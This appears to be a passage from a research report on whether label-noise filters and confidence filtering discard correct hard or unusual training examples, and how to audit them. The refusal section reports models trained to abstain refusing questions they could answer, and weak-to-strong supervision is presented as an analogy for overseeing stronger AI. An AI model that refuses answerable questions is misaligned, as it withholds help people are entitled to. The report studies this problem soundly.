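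In Minesweeper, rewarding safe play also increased success. A model that earned half a point if it avoided mines but didn't finish completed 77.4% of the puzzles, compared with 67.4% for a model rewarded only for finishing. Its error rate was 6.0%, compared with 17.0% for the other model. The researchers suspect that learning to play safely kept the model in positions from which it could still win.

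### Do the models refuse questions they could answer?

The results depend on the training method. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave the same reward for a correct answer and for admitting uncertainty, so abstaining never earned less reward than answering. A penalty for moving away from the original model kept the trained model from always abstaining. The trained model's accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms, and it abstained mainly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

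Replacing training answers with "I don't know" did worse in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which measured how often Qwen-2.5-7B refused questions that it could answer reliably from memory. This training raised the rate from 0% to 10.5% without any documents in the prompt, and from 35.5% to 67.8% with ten irrelevant documents. With the irrelevant documents, the share of responses that were either correct answers or justified refusals also rose, from 29.0% to 45.7%, so this combined score alone would have hidden the increase in unnecessary refusals. When the training examples included irrelevant documents, unnecessary refusals fell to 27.0% and the combined score reached 62.0%.

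Other training makes models refuse too little. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made models worse at recognizing unanswerable questions, and that larger models were hardly better at this than smaller ones. Refusing unanswerable questions loses no correct answers, and *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to refuse them about as well as much larger models. Learned refusal can also depend on the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable, and the model never refused correctly when tested without that instruction.

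A different approach leaves the answering model unchanged and trains a separate component to decide which answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared this with filtering by the model's own estimate that its answer was true. On TriviaQA, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, the separate selector raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. The difference was greatest at the 85% threshold, where filtering by the model's own estimate left only two of 2,000 answers. Many of the refusals had therefore come from a poor measure of confidence rather than from caution itself.

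Reinforcement learning gave no consistent gain in the same study. One possible reason is that if every sampled response to a question is an attempt to answer it, a higher penalty for errors lowers all the rewards equally and gives the model no signal to abstain. The selector also did poorly on a second set of questions, where 34% of its answers at the 85% threshold were wrong by automatic grading.

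That grading accepts only listed forms of an answer. When a person reviewed 62 responses that it had marked wrong, 40 were correct. The sample was not representative, so the overall error rate is unknown. Terven and colleagues used the same grading to train the selector, so the selector may have learned to withhold correct answers in unlisted forms.

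## Whether training on easy, trusted cases carries over to hard ones

Losing correct hard examples would matter less if a model could learn what it needs from easy ones, which researchers call easy-to-hard generalization. This is the best reply to the worry that filtering biases models toward easy, conventional behavior, because if the generalization is strong, dropping hard examples with doubtful labels removes many errors and does little harm.

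### Elementary-school questions and college exams

The best-known support for this reply comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024). It used four collections of questions: school science from grades 3 to 8, high school and college science and mathematics, trivia that requires combining several facts, and math word problems. Difficulty was measured in seven ways. Six were human measures, such as grade level, an expert's rating and the number of reasoning steps, and the seventh was based on how much difficulty smaller models had predicting the answer.

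They then gave a model either easy or hard examples and tested it only on hard questions. Their main measure was

supervision gap recovered = (E − U) / (H − U),

where E is accuracy after easy examples, H is accuracy after hard examples and U is accuracy with no examples. If a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples recover 80% of the gap.

For Llama-2-70B, an open model from 2023, easy examples usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap, but they recovered less when they were much easier than the test questions. On college questions, eighth-grade examples in the prompt recovered 74% of the gap, and third-grade examples 57%.

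Hase and colleagues gave the model only about ten examples in its prompt, or 160 when they trained it. Ten third-grade questions can't teach a model college physics, so the researchers inferred that the examples draw out knowledge the model already has.

They also tested what happens when hard questions are mislabeled twice as often as easy ones. On the high school and college questions, training on easy data gave better results on the hard test than training on hard data once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. Error rates that high are plausible for specialist questions.

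But this experiment compares easy data with the same amount of hard data. Someone filtering data has both, and must decide whether to keep the noisy hard examples alongside the clean easy ones. Keeping them could help even where replacing the easy examples with them would hurt.

### Reward models trained on easy problems

A model's ability to judge solutions may carry over to hard problems better than its ability to write them. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested this on competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. They trained a reward model on solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3, then used it to score solutions to problems from all five levels, with no answers provided for the hard ones.

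The reward model was useful for choosing among many attempts, and its advantage over majority voting was larger on harder problems. In programming, a reward model trained on introductory problems was similarly useful. Using it to choose the best of 16 programs raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 3.3% to 10.7% and the share of competition problems solved from 0% to 3%.

Using the reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter model helped much less with hard problems. Accuracy on levels 1 to 3 rose from 44.1% to 53.8%, but on levels 4 and 5 it rose only from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three more problems out of 262. The final model scored 34.0% overall, compared with 31.4% for one fine-tuned on all five levels, so easy supervision beat full supervision here, but most of the improvement was on easy problems.

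### What later tests found

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker transfer. They estimated difficulty from the published results of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty β, the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

They fitted these values for six question sets, sorted each set into ten equal groups by difficulty, and fine-tuned seven models on one group at a time. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, training a 14-billion-parameter model on the easiest group helped with nearby groups, but the benefit faded quickly from the middle of the range upward. Across the six sets, models sometimes did worse than before training when the training and test questions differed enough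 in difficulty. Training only on the hardest questions did not consistently help with easy ones either.

The difference from the 2024 results may come partly from how each study measured difficulty. Kordi and colleagues found little correlation between what people and models find hard. In mathematics, for example, the number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 in one dataset and −0.08 in another. Most filters drop what models find hard, so transfer from third-grade to college questions is only indirect evidence about what a model loses when its training data is filtered.

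The newer study, by Kordi and colleagues, also has weaknesses as evidence about filters. A filter usually keeps far more than the easiest tenth of the data, and some of the study's tenths had only about 100 examples. Kordi and colleagues don't report results for training and testing within the same tenth, so readers can't calculate what share of the benefit of training on hard data can be gained by training on easy data.

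Reinforcement learning on easy problems doesn't reliably improve results on hard ones. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on small planning problems improved results on larger ones with every method except plain fine-tuning. But in *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on mathematics problems from difficulty levels 1 and 2 improved results on level 3, while accuracy on level 5 stayed at 3% in at least one test. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) compared training on each of five difficulty levels and found that the hardest two gave the best average on a balanced test. In *Chart-RL* (2026), training on easy questions about charts slightly lowered scores on two benchmarks, while training on hard ones raised them.

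The hardest examples aren't always best either. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) trained a model on 3,036 easy, medium or hard programming questions. Training on medium questions led to better results on the medium and hard parts of a coding benchmark, while training on hard questions alone lagged behind. A model that almost never solves a problem gets few rewards to learn from. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), where a stronger model guided a weaker one's own attempts, training on only very easy or only very hard problems generally did worse than training on a mixture.

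This suggests that the cutoff matters a lot. Dropping the few examples far beyond a model's ability could help, as it seems to have done for preference pairs in Selective DPO, but keeping only easy examples could limit what the model learns.

The cleanest evidence comes from translation. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) varied the share of hard examples while keeping the amount of data and the quality checks the same. The share of specialist terms translated correctly rose from 78.7% with only easy examples to 89.9% with only hard ones. Making a quarter of the examples hard produced 71% of that gain, so a filter that removes only some of the hard examples may do much less damage than one that removes them all. A general measure of translation quality hardly changed, from 66.5 with only easy examples to between 67.0 and 67.4 with any of the mixtures that contained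 hard ones, so anyone checking only that measure would have missed most of the loss from leaving out hard examples.

These experiments mostly used clean labels or answers that software could check. They show that hard examples can be valuable when their feedback is right, but not how many wrong labels would cancel that value. The experiments with Selective Backprop show that noise can reverse the result.

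### Weak-to-strong training

Another approach is to keep the hard examples, accept unreliable labels for them, and rely on a capable model to see past the errors. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves:

1. Train a small model, the weak supervisor, on gold labels and have it label new examples.
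2. Train a larger model, the strong student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on gold labels, to find the best result it could reach.

The result is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is a model's accuracy and the ceiling is the copy trained on gold labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. Unlike the measure that Hase and colleagues used, this one starts from the supervisor's accuracy and not from the untrained model's.

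GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 language tasks when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward model, students usually recovered only about 10%.

A student can also learn its supervisor's mistakes. To discourage this, Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss, which trains the student toward a mixture of the weak label and its own answer:

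target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer.

The weak label is a probability. The student's own answer is 1 if its probability is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, with the threshold set so that half of each batch counts as 1. Suppose the weak label gives a statement a 20% chance of being true, and the student's own answer is 1, or "true". With α = 0.5, the target is the average of the two, 60%, which favors the student's answer over the weak label.

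Giving weight to the student's own answers during training raised the median gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. For the largest students, this weight, α, rose from zero to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. Once α passes 0.5, the student's answer determines which side of 50% the target falls on, whatever the weak label. That helps if the student is right, but it would also protect the student's confident mistakes from correction.

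Burns and colleagues also tried an ordinary confidence filter, keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. In preliminary tests, the filter helped when the weak labels were only about 60% accurate, but stopped helping when accuracy reached around 70% to 80%.

They also tested easy-to-hard transfer directly with chess puzzles. Models trained on easy puzzles with correct answers improved on average, often even on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training. On the hardest puzzles, the models did no better than before training, or slightly worse.

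More recent methods recover much more of the gap on some tasks. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic set AI agents to work on the problem. People had already tuned four methods, including one that kept only confident weak labels, and the best of the four recovered 23% of the gap on a test of chat preferences. The agents' best method recovered 97% on the same test.

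Some of the agents' methods dropped data and others kept it all. One method kept only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the strong model's internal representation. It favored examples with many close neighbors, which should put rare examples at a disadvantage, but it still recovered 75%. Another method kept every example, estimated how likely each label was to be right, and recovered 78%. Discarding half of the data did little harm, at least to average performance.

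The agents could check their test scores without limit, so these figures may be too optimistic. When Wen and colleagues tried the 78% method in Anthropic's production training, it improved the result by only half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they failed to elicit the larger model's knowledge.

### Using the model's own labels when it knows the answer

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) decide for each question whether to use the weak label. They train a classifier to estimate the probability that the strong model knows the answer, using records of whether it correctly answered a separate set of science questions with gold labels.

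If the estimate is above 80%, the strong model's own answer becomes the label. Otherwise, training keeps the weak label but smooths it, using

new label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × average label of similar questions.

Smoothing averages labels across questions, giving more weight to questions that the strong model represents in a similar way. If the weak label gives an answer a 46% chance of being right and similar questions are all labeled "right", smoothing raises that to 51%. It can reverse a label only if the label was between about 44% and 56%, so most hard questions keep roughly their original labels.

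This method ignores the outside label on questions the model seems to know and keeps the label on the rest. This reverses the usual filter, which drops the cases the model finds hard.

The table shows the percentage of the performance gap that a 14-billion-parameter student recovered. SciQ has science questions, BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, and CosmosQA tests commonsense reading. A negative figure means the student did worse than its supervisor.

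| | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 supervisor, plain fine-tuning | 46.0 | 3.9 | 21.4 |
| GPT-2 supervisor, confidence loss | 61.0 | −10.8 | 27.5 |
| GPT-2 supervisor, selective method | 64.8 | 14.9 | 35.2 |
| Stronger supervisor, plain fine-tuning | 44.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 |
| Stronger supervisor, classifier trained but not used to choose labels | 64.4 | 33.1 | 29.7 |
| Stronger supervisor, selective method | 70.8 | 40.7 | 44.6 |

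The selective method did best in every column, but choosing labels explains only part of its advantage. Training the classifier also gives the student extra training on gold labels, which plain fine-tuning lacks. With the stronger supervisor, that extra training alone accounts for about three quarters of the gain on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and a little over a third on CosmosQA.

Lang and colleagues didn't test a version that drops the questions the model can't answer, or report accuracy on those questions separately. We therefore can't tell from the results whether keeping hard questions caused the improvement. A GPT-2 supervisor is right only 65% of the time on SciQ overall, so its labels may help little on the hardest questions.

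The classifier also has to work on unfamiliar questions. Lang and colleagues measured how often it ranks a question the model can answer above one it can't, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. After training on school science, the classifier was right 89% of the time on SciQ but only 48% on grade-school math word problems. A classifier trained on the math problems themselves was right 69% of the time. So choosing which labels to trust depends on the same kind of transfer that is in doubt, and that transfer failed on mathematics.

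### Rules that easy cases cannot reveal

From 1901 to 2099, every year divisible by four is a leap year. A model trained on calendar questions from that period could learn either "every fourth year" or the full rule, under which 2100 is not a leap year. Both rules fit the data, and more data from those years would not distinguish them. A language model may still apply the full rule to 2100, because that rule probably appeared in its earlier training data. Easy-to-hard generalization should work best in cases like this, where earlier training has already covered the rule that the hard cases require.

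Training on easy, trusted cases can't be relied on to carry over to hard ones when the rule is new to the model. Suppose a hospital normally gives antibiotics at once to patients with a certain kind of fever, but staff must call the transplant team first if the patient has had a transplant. Of 10,000 training records, 50 involve transplant patients. Those 50 contradict the usual pattern, so they have a high loss, and a filter that drops the 1% of records with the highest loss could remove them all. Every remaining record would then support giving antibiotics at once.

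The benchmarks in this research mostly test public knowledge, much of which a large model has already seen. They can show well whether easy examples draw out that knowledge, but they provide little evidence about what happens with a local rule like the hospital's.

Easy cases may lead a model to apply a different rule even when it has already learned the right one. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) introduced datasets with conspicuous features unrelated to whether an answer was true. These features misled every prompting and probing method in the study, including those that rely on easy-to-hard generalization. Combining several predictors only partly solved the problem. The paper warns that earlier results may have been too optimistic because they came from idealized datasets.

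An unusual case can also look easy. In the hospital example, a model that has learned the ordinary treatment may recommend it with high confidence for transplant patients, even though it is wrong for them. Lang and colleagues' method would then treat the model's answers as reliable and replace the hospital's correct labels with them.

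## How the bias could be detected

Detecting the bias requires auditing the data to see which correct examples the filter drops, and running a training experiment to see whether dropping them changes the model.

### Why average accuracy can't show it

*DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) compared methods for pruning image datasets. These methods remove examples to save computation, not to filter out wrong labels, but they choose examples by signs similar to those used to detect wrong labels. One method, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the examples on which a model's predictions fluctuate most during training. With one network on CIFAR-100, it arguably had the best average accuracy but had very low accuracy on the worst class. When it kept a tenth of the data, it removed whole classes, and it cut most heavily from classes that were already hard for the model.

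A model's average score can also stay level while the model loses abilities. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, describes a study of three models that learned from rewards they generated themselves. The models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while the share they solved in one attempt stayed flat or rose. This can happen if a model becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve.

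Filtering the test set too makes the test even less informative. *Counsel* (2026), which presents a dataset for evaluating AI judges, ran two models on a set of data-analysis tasks and discarded any task that fewer than half of the attempts completed correctly. It did this because some tasks were underspecified, and it acknowledges that the remaining set is easier. The filtering does little harm there because *Counsel* tests the judges, not the models doing the tasks. In a test of the models themselves, it would hide failures on the discarded tasks, so the test cases have to come from the unfiltered data.

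### Comparing kept and dropped data

The easiest audit is to sort the unfiltered data by topic, difficulty, rarity and stakes, and compare what fraction of each group the filter keeps. *CuraWeb* (2026) does this for topics in web text, with separate charts for all documents before filtering, those kept and those removed. Sorting by stakes is harder because someone who knows the subject has to decide which errors would be serious.

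In *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much computer code survives the quality filters that developers use on web text. They used four filters to select 40% of about 30 million documents, and identified code with a simple classifier. They also tried random selection and their own method, which favors documents unlike those already selected. They then trained a small language model on each selection, with the same extra code added, and measured how badly it predicted code. The retention rates in the table are estimates that assume random selection kept 40% of the code.

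| Selection method | Code documents kept | Estimated retention rate | Error in predicting code (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity-based | 1,879 | 75% | 0.625 |
| DCLM-fastText | 1,544 | 62% | 0.637 |
| NemoCurator | 1,378 | 55% | 0.638 |
| Random | 1,003 | 40% | 0.645 |
| QuRater | 837 | 33% | 0.640 |
| Dolma3-fastText | 712 | 28% | 0.656 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that quality filters retain too little code. All four filters keep less code than the diversity-based method, but that method deliberately favors unusual documents. Only QuRater and Dolma3-fastText keep less code than random selection. DCLM-fastText, the filter the paper mainly criticizes, keeps about 1.5 times as much code as random selection. The QuRater model predicted code slightly better than the random-selection model despite having fewer code documents, so a low retention rate doesn't establish that the model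 is worse.

The experiment shows how a good average can hide a weakness. When the models trained on web text alone, DCLM-fastText gave the best average on seven general tests, 50.2% compared with 48.9% for the diversity-based method, but its error on code was 4% higher.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) estimates that common rule-based filters, which were designed for ordinary prose, would have removed 80% to 88% of the text in each of three collections of web pages, on science and engineering, code, and mathematics. That is about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of the unique text in the model's training mix. Showing that this is a bias would also require the removal rate for ordinary pages and an estimate of how much of the removed text was worth keeping.

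An audit can mislead if it classifies examples using the same signal that the filter used to reject them. Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026), in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, encountered this problem with data for solar construction robots, which must notice workers who are kneeling or bending. These poses are rare in the data, hard to detect and dangerous to miss. The filter mostly rejected people whose joints the software could not locate with enough certainty. When the researchers assigned each rejected person to the nearest pose, kneeling and bending seemed more common among the rejects. But the same uncertain joint locations had determined both the rejection and the assigned pose. Adding similar noise to well-measured poses produced about the same share of apparent kneeling and bending, so the comparison could not establish a bias.

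Agarwal and colleagues then identified the poses in four other ways, two of which didn't use the joints at all. Depending on the method, the filter accepted kneeling and bending workers at 0.26 to 0.66 times the rate for everyone else. Loosening the limit on joint uncertainty narrowed the gap, which suggests that the limit caused much of it. The evidence is still indirect, because a partly hidden worker can resemble a kneeling one, and nobody had checked the rejected images by hand. The researchers recommend checking samples of both accepted and rejected images this way.

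### Checking labels on both sides of the filter

Because a good filter drops more examples where more labels are wrong, unequal retention rates don't prove a bias. Auditors also need gold labels for random samples of both the kept and the dropped examples of each kind. If the filter kept K examples and dropped D, and the samples suggest that shares a and b of them are correct, the retention rate among correct examples is

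Ka / (Ka + Db).

Checking only the dropped examples can give the opposite impression, as these invented figures for 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard answers show.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 900 | 100 |
| Correct answers dropped | 18 | 20 |
| Wrong answers dropped | 90 | 810 |
| Share of dropped answers that were correct | 17% | 2% |
| Retention rate among correct answers | 98% | 80% |

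The filter is ten times as likely to drop a correct answer to a hard problem as one to an easy problem, but someone who looked only at the dropped answers would think it was more likely to drop answers to easy problems.

*TinyV* (2025) re-examined 226,000 answers that an automatic mathematics checker had rejected. It counted an answer as correct if two language models agreed that it was, and 38.5% met that test. Most of the checker's mistakes involved answers in another language, format or notation, so it was penalizing unconventional ways of writing a right answer. The share of rejected answers that were correct was highest, above 50%, for a collection of Chinese school problems. Models may have given more correct answers to those problems, so the higher share doesn't mean the checker was harsher on them.

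*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements, with a program checking each one. One author judged by hand 101 counterexamples that the program had accepted and 76 that it had rejected, and disagreed with the program on two in each group. This is reassuring, but two errors in 76 are compatible with a true error rate as high as about 9%, and the sample is too small to compare easy statements with hard ones.

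A much larger test found the pattern expected from the bias. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to judge solutions to 4,444 problems without seeing the known answers. They sorted the problems into four groups by how often the models could solve them. The judges accepted correct solutions less often on harder problems, but their success at rejecting wrong solutions showed no consistent trend. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier of this type rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

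Auditors also need a rule for what counts as a false discard. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), a speech-recognition paper, separates "hard-valid" recordings from invalid ones. A strong accent, background noise or a rare name makes a recording hard, while a corrupt transcript makes it invalid. Speakers of the language settle unclear cases. A third category holds valid recordings that were left out on purpose, such as those containing digits, so that nobody mistakes a choice about scope for a judgment about quality.

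### How many dropped examples to check

Auditors need large random samples to find rare cases. Suppose 0.2% of the discarded cases are high-stakes. A random sample of 1,000 then has about a 13.5% chance (0.998¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing none of them. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, auditors need ln(0.05)/ln(0.998) cases, or about 1,500. Even that sample would contain only three high-stakes cases on average, too few to estimate how often the filter was wrong about them. To collect 30, auditors would need to sample about 15,000 discarded cases.

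These figures hold only if the filter's mistakes are independent, and they often aren't. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested programs that language models wrote to check the work of AI agents. Programs that rejected every attempt at their task, good or bad, caused 88% to 96% of all false rejections. An audit of many attempts at a few tasks could easily miss such programs. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight attempts at the same problem. By the usual formula for clustered samples, checking all eight gives only as much information as checking 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53), or 1.7, independent attempts. Checking one or two attempts at each of many problems is better.

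A random sample of rejected examples can also correct a filtered test set. Suppose testers include everything the filter keeps, plus each rejected example with a probability of 5%, and give the rejected ones a weight of 20. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) gives the general formula for estimating the average loss on all n examples:

(1/n) Σ (Qᵢ/Pᵢ) ℓᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, Pᵢ is the probability of including it, and Qᵢ is 1 if the testers include it and 0 otherwise. A rejected example contributes 20ℓᵢ one time in twenty and nothing the rest of the time, so on average it contributes 0.05 × 20ℓᵢ = ℓᵢ, exactly what it would contribute to the full dataset. The estimate is therefore unbiased.

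Any one estimate can still be far off. The variance of each rejected example's contribution is ℓᵢ²(1/Pᵢ − 1), which is 19ℓᵢ² when Pᵢ is 5%. *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (2018) explains that larger weights increase the variance, so the estimate needs more data to reach the same accuracy. Filters make this worse by rejecting high-loss examples, because the variance grows with the square of the loss.

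Suppose a test set has 8,000 kept examples with a loss of 0.2 each and 2,000 rejected examples with a loss of 3 each. The true average loss is 0.76, but the kept examples alone give 0.2. An estimate that uses a 5% sample of the rejected examples, and counts each sampled one 20 times, would typically be within about 0.06 of the true average, which is close enough to reveal the difference. The estimate is of little use for a kind of case with only ten rejected examples, because the sample would miss all ten 60% of the time and would otherwise count each one it included as 20.

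The model must not have trained on any of these examples, or its loss on them will be too low. The estimate also measures loss against the recorded labels, some of which are wrong. With gold labels for the 8,000 kept examples and the 100 or so sampled rejects, the same weights would estimate the model's true error. Checking only a weighted sample of the kept examples would take less work.

Targeted sampling finds rare cases with fewer labels. Suppose a filter has discarded 100,000 cases, 200 of them high-stakes, and a keyword search flags 2,000 of the discarded cases, including 150 of the high-stakes ones. If auditors check 400 of the flagged cases and 600 of the rest, they can expect to find about 30 high-stakes cases, compared with two in a random sample of 1,000. To estimate the total number of high-stakes cases, they count each one found among the flagged cases as 5 and each one found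 among the rest as about 163.

The estimate is still unbiased, but it depends heavily on the cases the search missed. About three times in four, the 600 unflagged cases will include no high-stakes ones, and the estimate will be around 150. If they include one, the estimate rises to about 313. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), which samples risky situations for robots in this way, recommends measuring the gain in precision instead of assuming it.

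### Planting hard examples

Auditors can add hard examples whose correct labels they already know and count how many pass the filter, which avoids having to label the dropped data. They should also add ordinary examples with correct labels for comparison, and some with wrong labels to check that the filter removes them.

The table compares two of the filters that Forouzesh and Thiran tested on images they had made hard in three ways. One filter keeps about half of the images, those the network classified correctly most often during training. The other is their own distance-based filter. The rates for all correct images are calculated from their published results.

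| Source of difficulty | Past accuracy: all correct images kept | Past accuracy: hard correct images kept | Distance and past predictions: all correct images kept | Distance and past predictions: hard correct images kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few images in the class | 60% | 0.3% | 86% | 61% |
| Varied images | 62% | 41% | 84% | 68% |
| Close to another class | 71% | 59% | 96% | 77% |

Both filters dropped hard images more often than other correct images in every test, but the size of the gap varied greatly. A developer who planted only images close to another class might accept the past-accuracy filter, even though it would remove nearly every rare class. The planted examples therefore have to be hard in the same way as the cases that matter.

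Planting can also spoil the test. If auditors add 500 images of a rare disease to a dataset that had 80, the disease is no longer so rare, and the filter may keep images it would otherwise have dropped. Planting a few at a time and repeating the filtering would avoid this but would take more computation.

### Training matched models

To find out whether the lost examples matter, researchers can train the same model on four versions of the data. The first is all the data, and the second is the filtered data. The third is a random subset of the same size as the filtered data. The fourth is also chosen at random, but with as many examples at each level of difficulty as the filter kept.

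| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| All data and random subset | The effect of having fewer examples |
| Random subset and difficulty-matched subset | The effect of a different mix of easy and hard examples |
| Difficulty-matched subset and filtered data | The effect of which examples the filter keeps at each level |

The measure of difficulty can't be the filter's own score, or the matched subset will be nearly the same as the filtered data. A human rating or an unrelated model's success rate would be better. The four runs also need the same number of training steps and several repetitions each.

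*Organize the Web* (2025) used a similar control for web text. It kept the mix of topics and formats that a quality filter produced, but picked documents at random within each combination of topic and format. For one filter, this reproduced 84% of the average performance gain, so most of the gain came from changing the mix. For DCLM-fastText, it reproduced only 35%.

*Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models* (Shevchenko and Bruches, 2026) compared filtering with random removal on three Russian text datasets. Its main filter, Confident Learning, drops an example when models trained on the rest of the data confidently predict a different label. The scores below are F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100 that here weights every class equally.

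| Dataset | Share removed | All data | Confident Learning | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in forum posts | 3.7% | 93.5 | 93.2 | 93.3 |
| Acceptability of sentences | 18.4% | 66.4 | 62.6 | 61.0 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 35.5% | 64.4 | 65.8 | 52.3 |

The abstract reports that targeted removal beat random removal on all three datasets, but on the forum posts Confident Learning did very slightly worse than random removal. On sentence acceptability, the filter lowered the score by 3.7 points, while removing the same number of examples at random lowered it by 5.4. The examples the filter removed were therefore less useful than average, though removing them still lowered the score.

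Of the 1,567 sentences that the filter removed, 1,289 came from the smaller class, "unacceptable". The control removed sentences at random, which leaves the balance of classes about the same, so it can't show whether the filter did damage by making a small class smaller. Removing 1,289 random sentences from that class and 278 from the other would test this. Shevchenko and Bruches also trained each model only once and didn't check the removed labels by hand. On the smallest dataset, removing a random 11% of examples lowered the score by 5.9 points, a surprisingly large drop that suggests results vary a lot between runs.

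Researchers should then compare the four models on each kind of case separately. LNMBench's breakdown by class revealed that a filter had erased two skin diseases. Vysogorets and colleagues report accuracy on the worst class, the gap between the best and worst classes, and the spread across all of them. Confidence thresholds can affect groups within a class differently, so the breakdown should include any group that a misleading cue might affect. Each group needs enough test cases, because with only 100, a model that is right half the time could easily score anywhere from 40% to 60%.

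To detect a bias against unconventional answers, the comparison should include how many problems each model solves within several attempts and how many different valid methods it uses, which people or another model would have to count by sorting the solutions. It would also help to check whether the wrongly discarded examples share features, such as length or language, because errors in the same direction do more damage than scattered ones.

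### Where gold labels could come from

All this depends on gold labels, which are scarcest where the feedback is least reliable. Automatic error detection can't replace them. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) points out that Confident Learning relies on most labels being correct, because its confidence scores come from a model trained on the labels being checked. The method could therefore fail on a small group whose labels are mostly wrong, like the mislabeled exceptions in Waterbirds.

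Later outcomes can settle some cases. A biopsy may resolve a doubtful scan months later, and an experiment's results may show whether it was worth running. But these outcomes exist only for cases that someone followed up, and those may be the less doubtful ones.

Expert panels can judge cases that have no later outcome, but their verdicts depend on the instructions they are given. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 programs that had passed a weak set of tests and failed a stricter one. It used a written specification to separate programs that were wrong from those that had failed for other reasons, such as a faulty test. Over four versions of the specification, the share judged wrong fell from 69% to 48%. An audit should therefore report how much its result depends on the unsettled cases. If experts find that 30 of 100 dropped examples were correct and 50 were wrong, and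 can't decide about the other 20, then between 30 and 50 of the examples were wrongly dropped.

Panels of models are cheaper, but their errors overlap. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading models used as judges provide about as much information as two independent votes.

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, which gives some hope for hard problems. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), people marked each step in three models' solutions to very difficult mathematics problems. When the models judged their own steps, their judgments matched the human marks more often than their steps were correct. Approving every step would have matched the marks only as often as the steps were correct, so the models could recognize at least some of their mistakes. However, Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that model judges would still reject too many correct solutions to the hardest problems.

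Proof checkers provide much stronger labels for mathematics, but, as in JURY-RL, the formal statement may not match the original problem. According to Gupta and Joshi, an audit of five benchmarks of formal proofs reported 4,833 issues, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. Correct answers that are hard to formalize also get no gold label. If the filter drops these answers more often than proved ones, a retention rate based only on proved answers will overstate the share of correct answers that the filter keeps.

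Developers can sometimes create hard problems whose answers they know in advance. For example, finding an integral can be very hard, but differentiating the answer checks it. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) trained a model to write such problems and verified each problem and its answer without relying on the models that would attempt it. A problem could therefore count as valid even if every attempt failed, and the share of candidates that met this description rose from 4.6% in the first round of training to 8.7% in the third. Auditors could hide the answers and use these problems to test a majority-vote filter on cases where the majority is wrong. The approach works only where answers are easy to check, so auditors couldn't use it to test whether a filter discards good judgments about research proposals.

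### Results that would count against the bias

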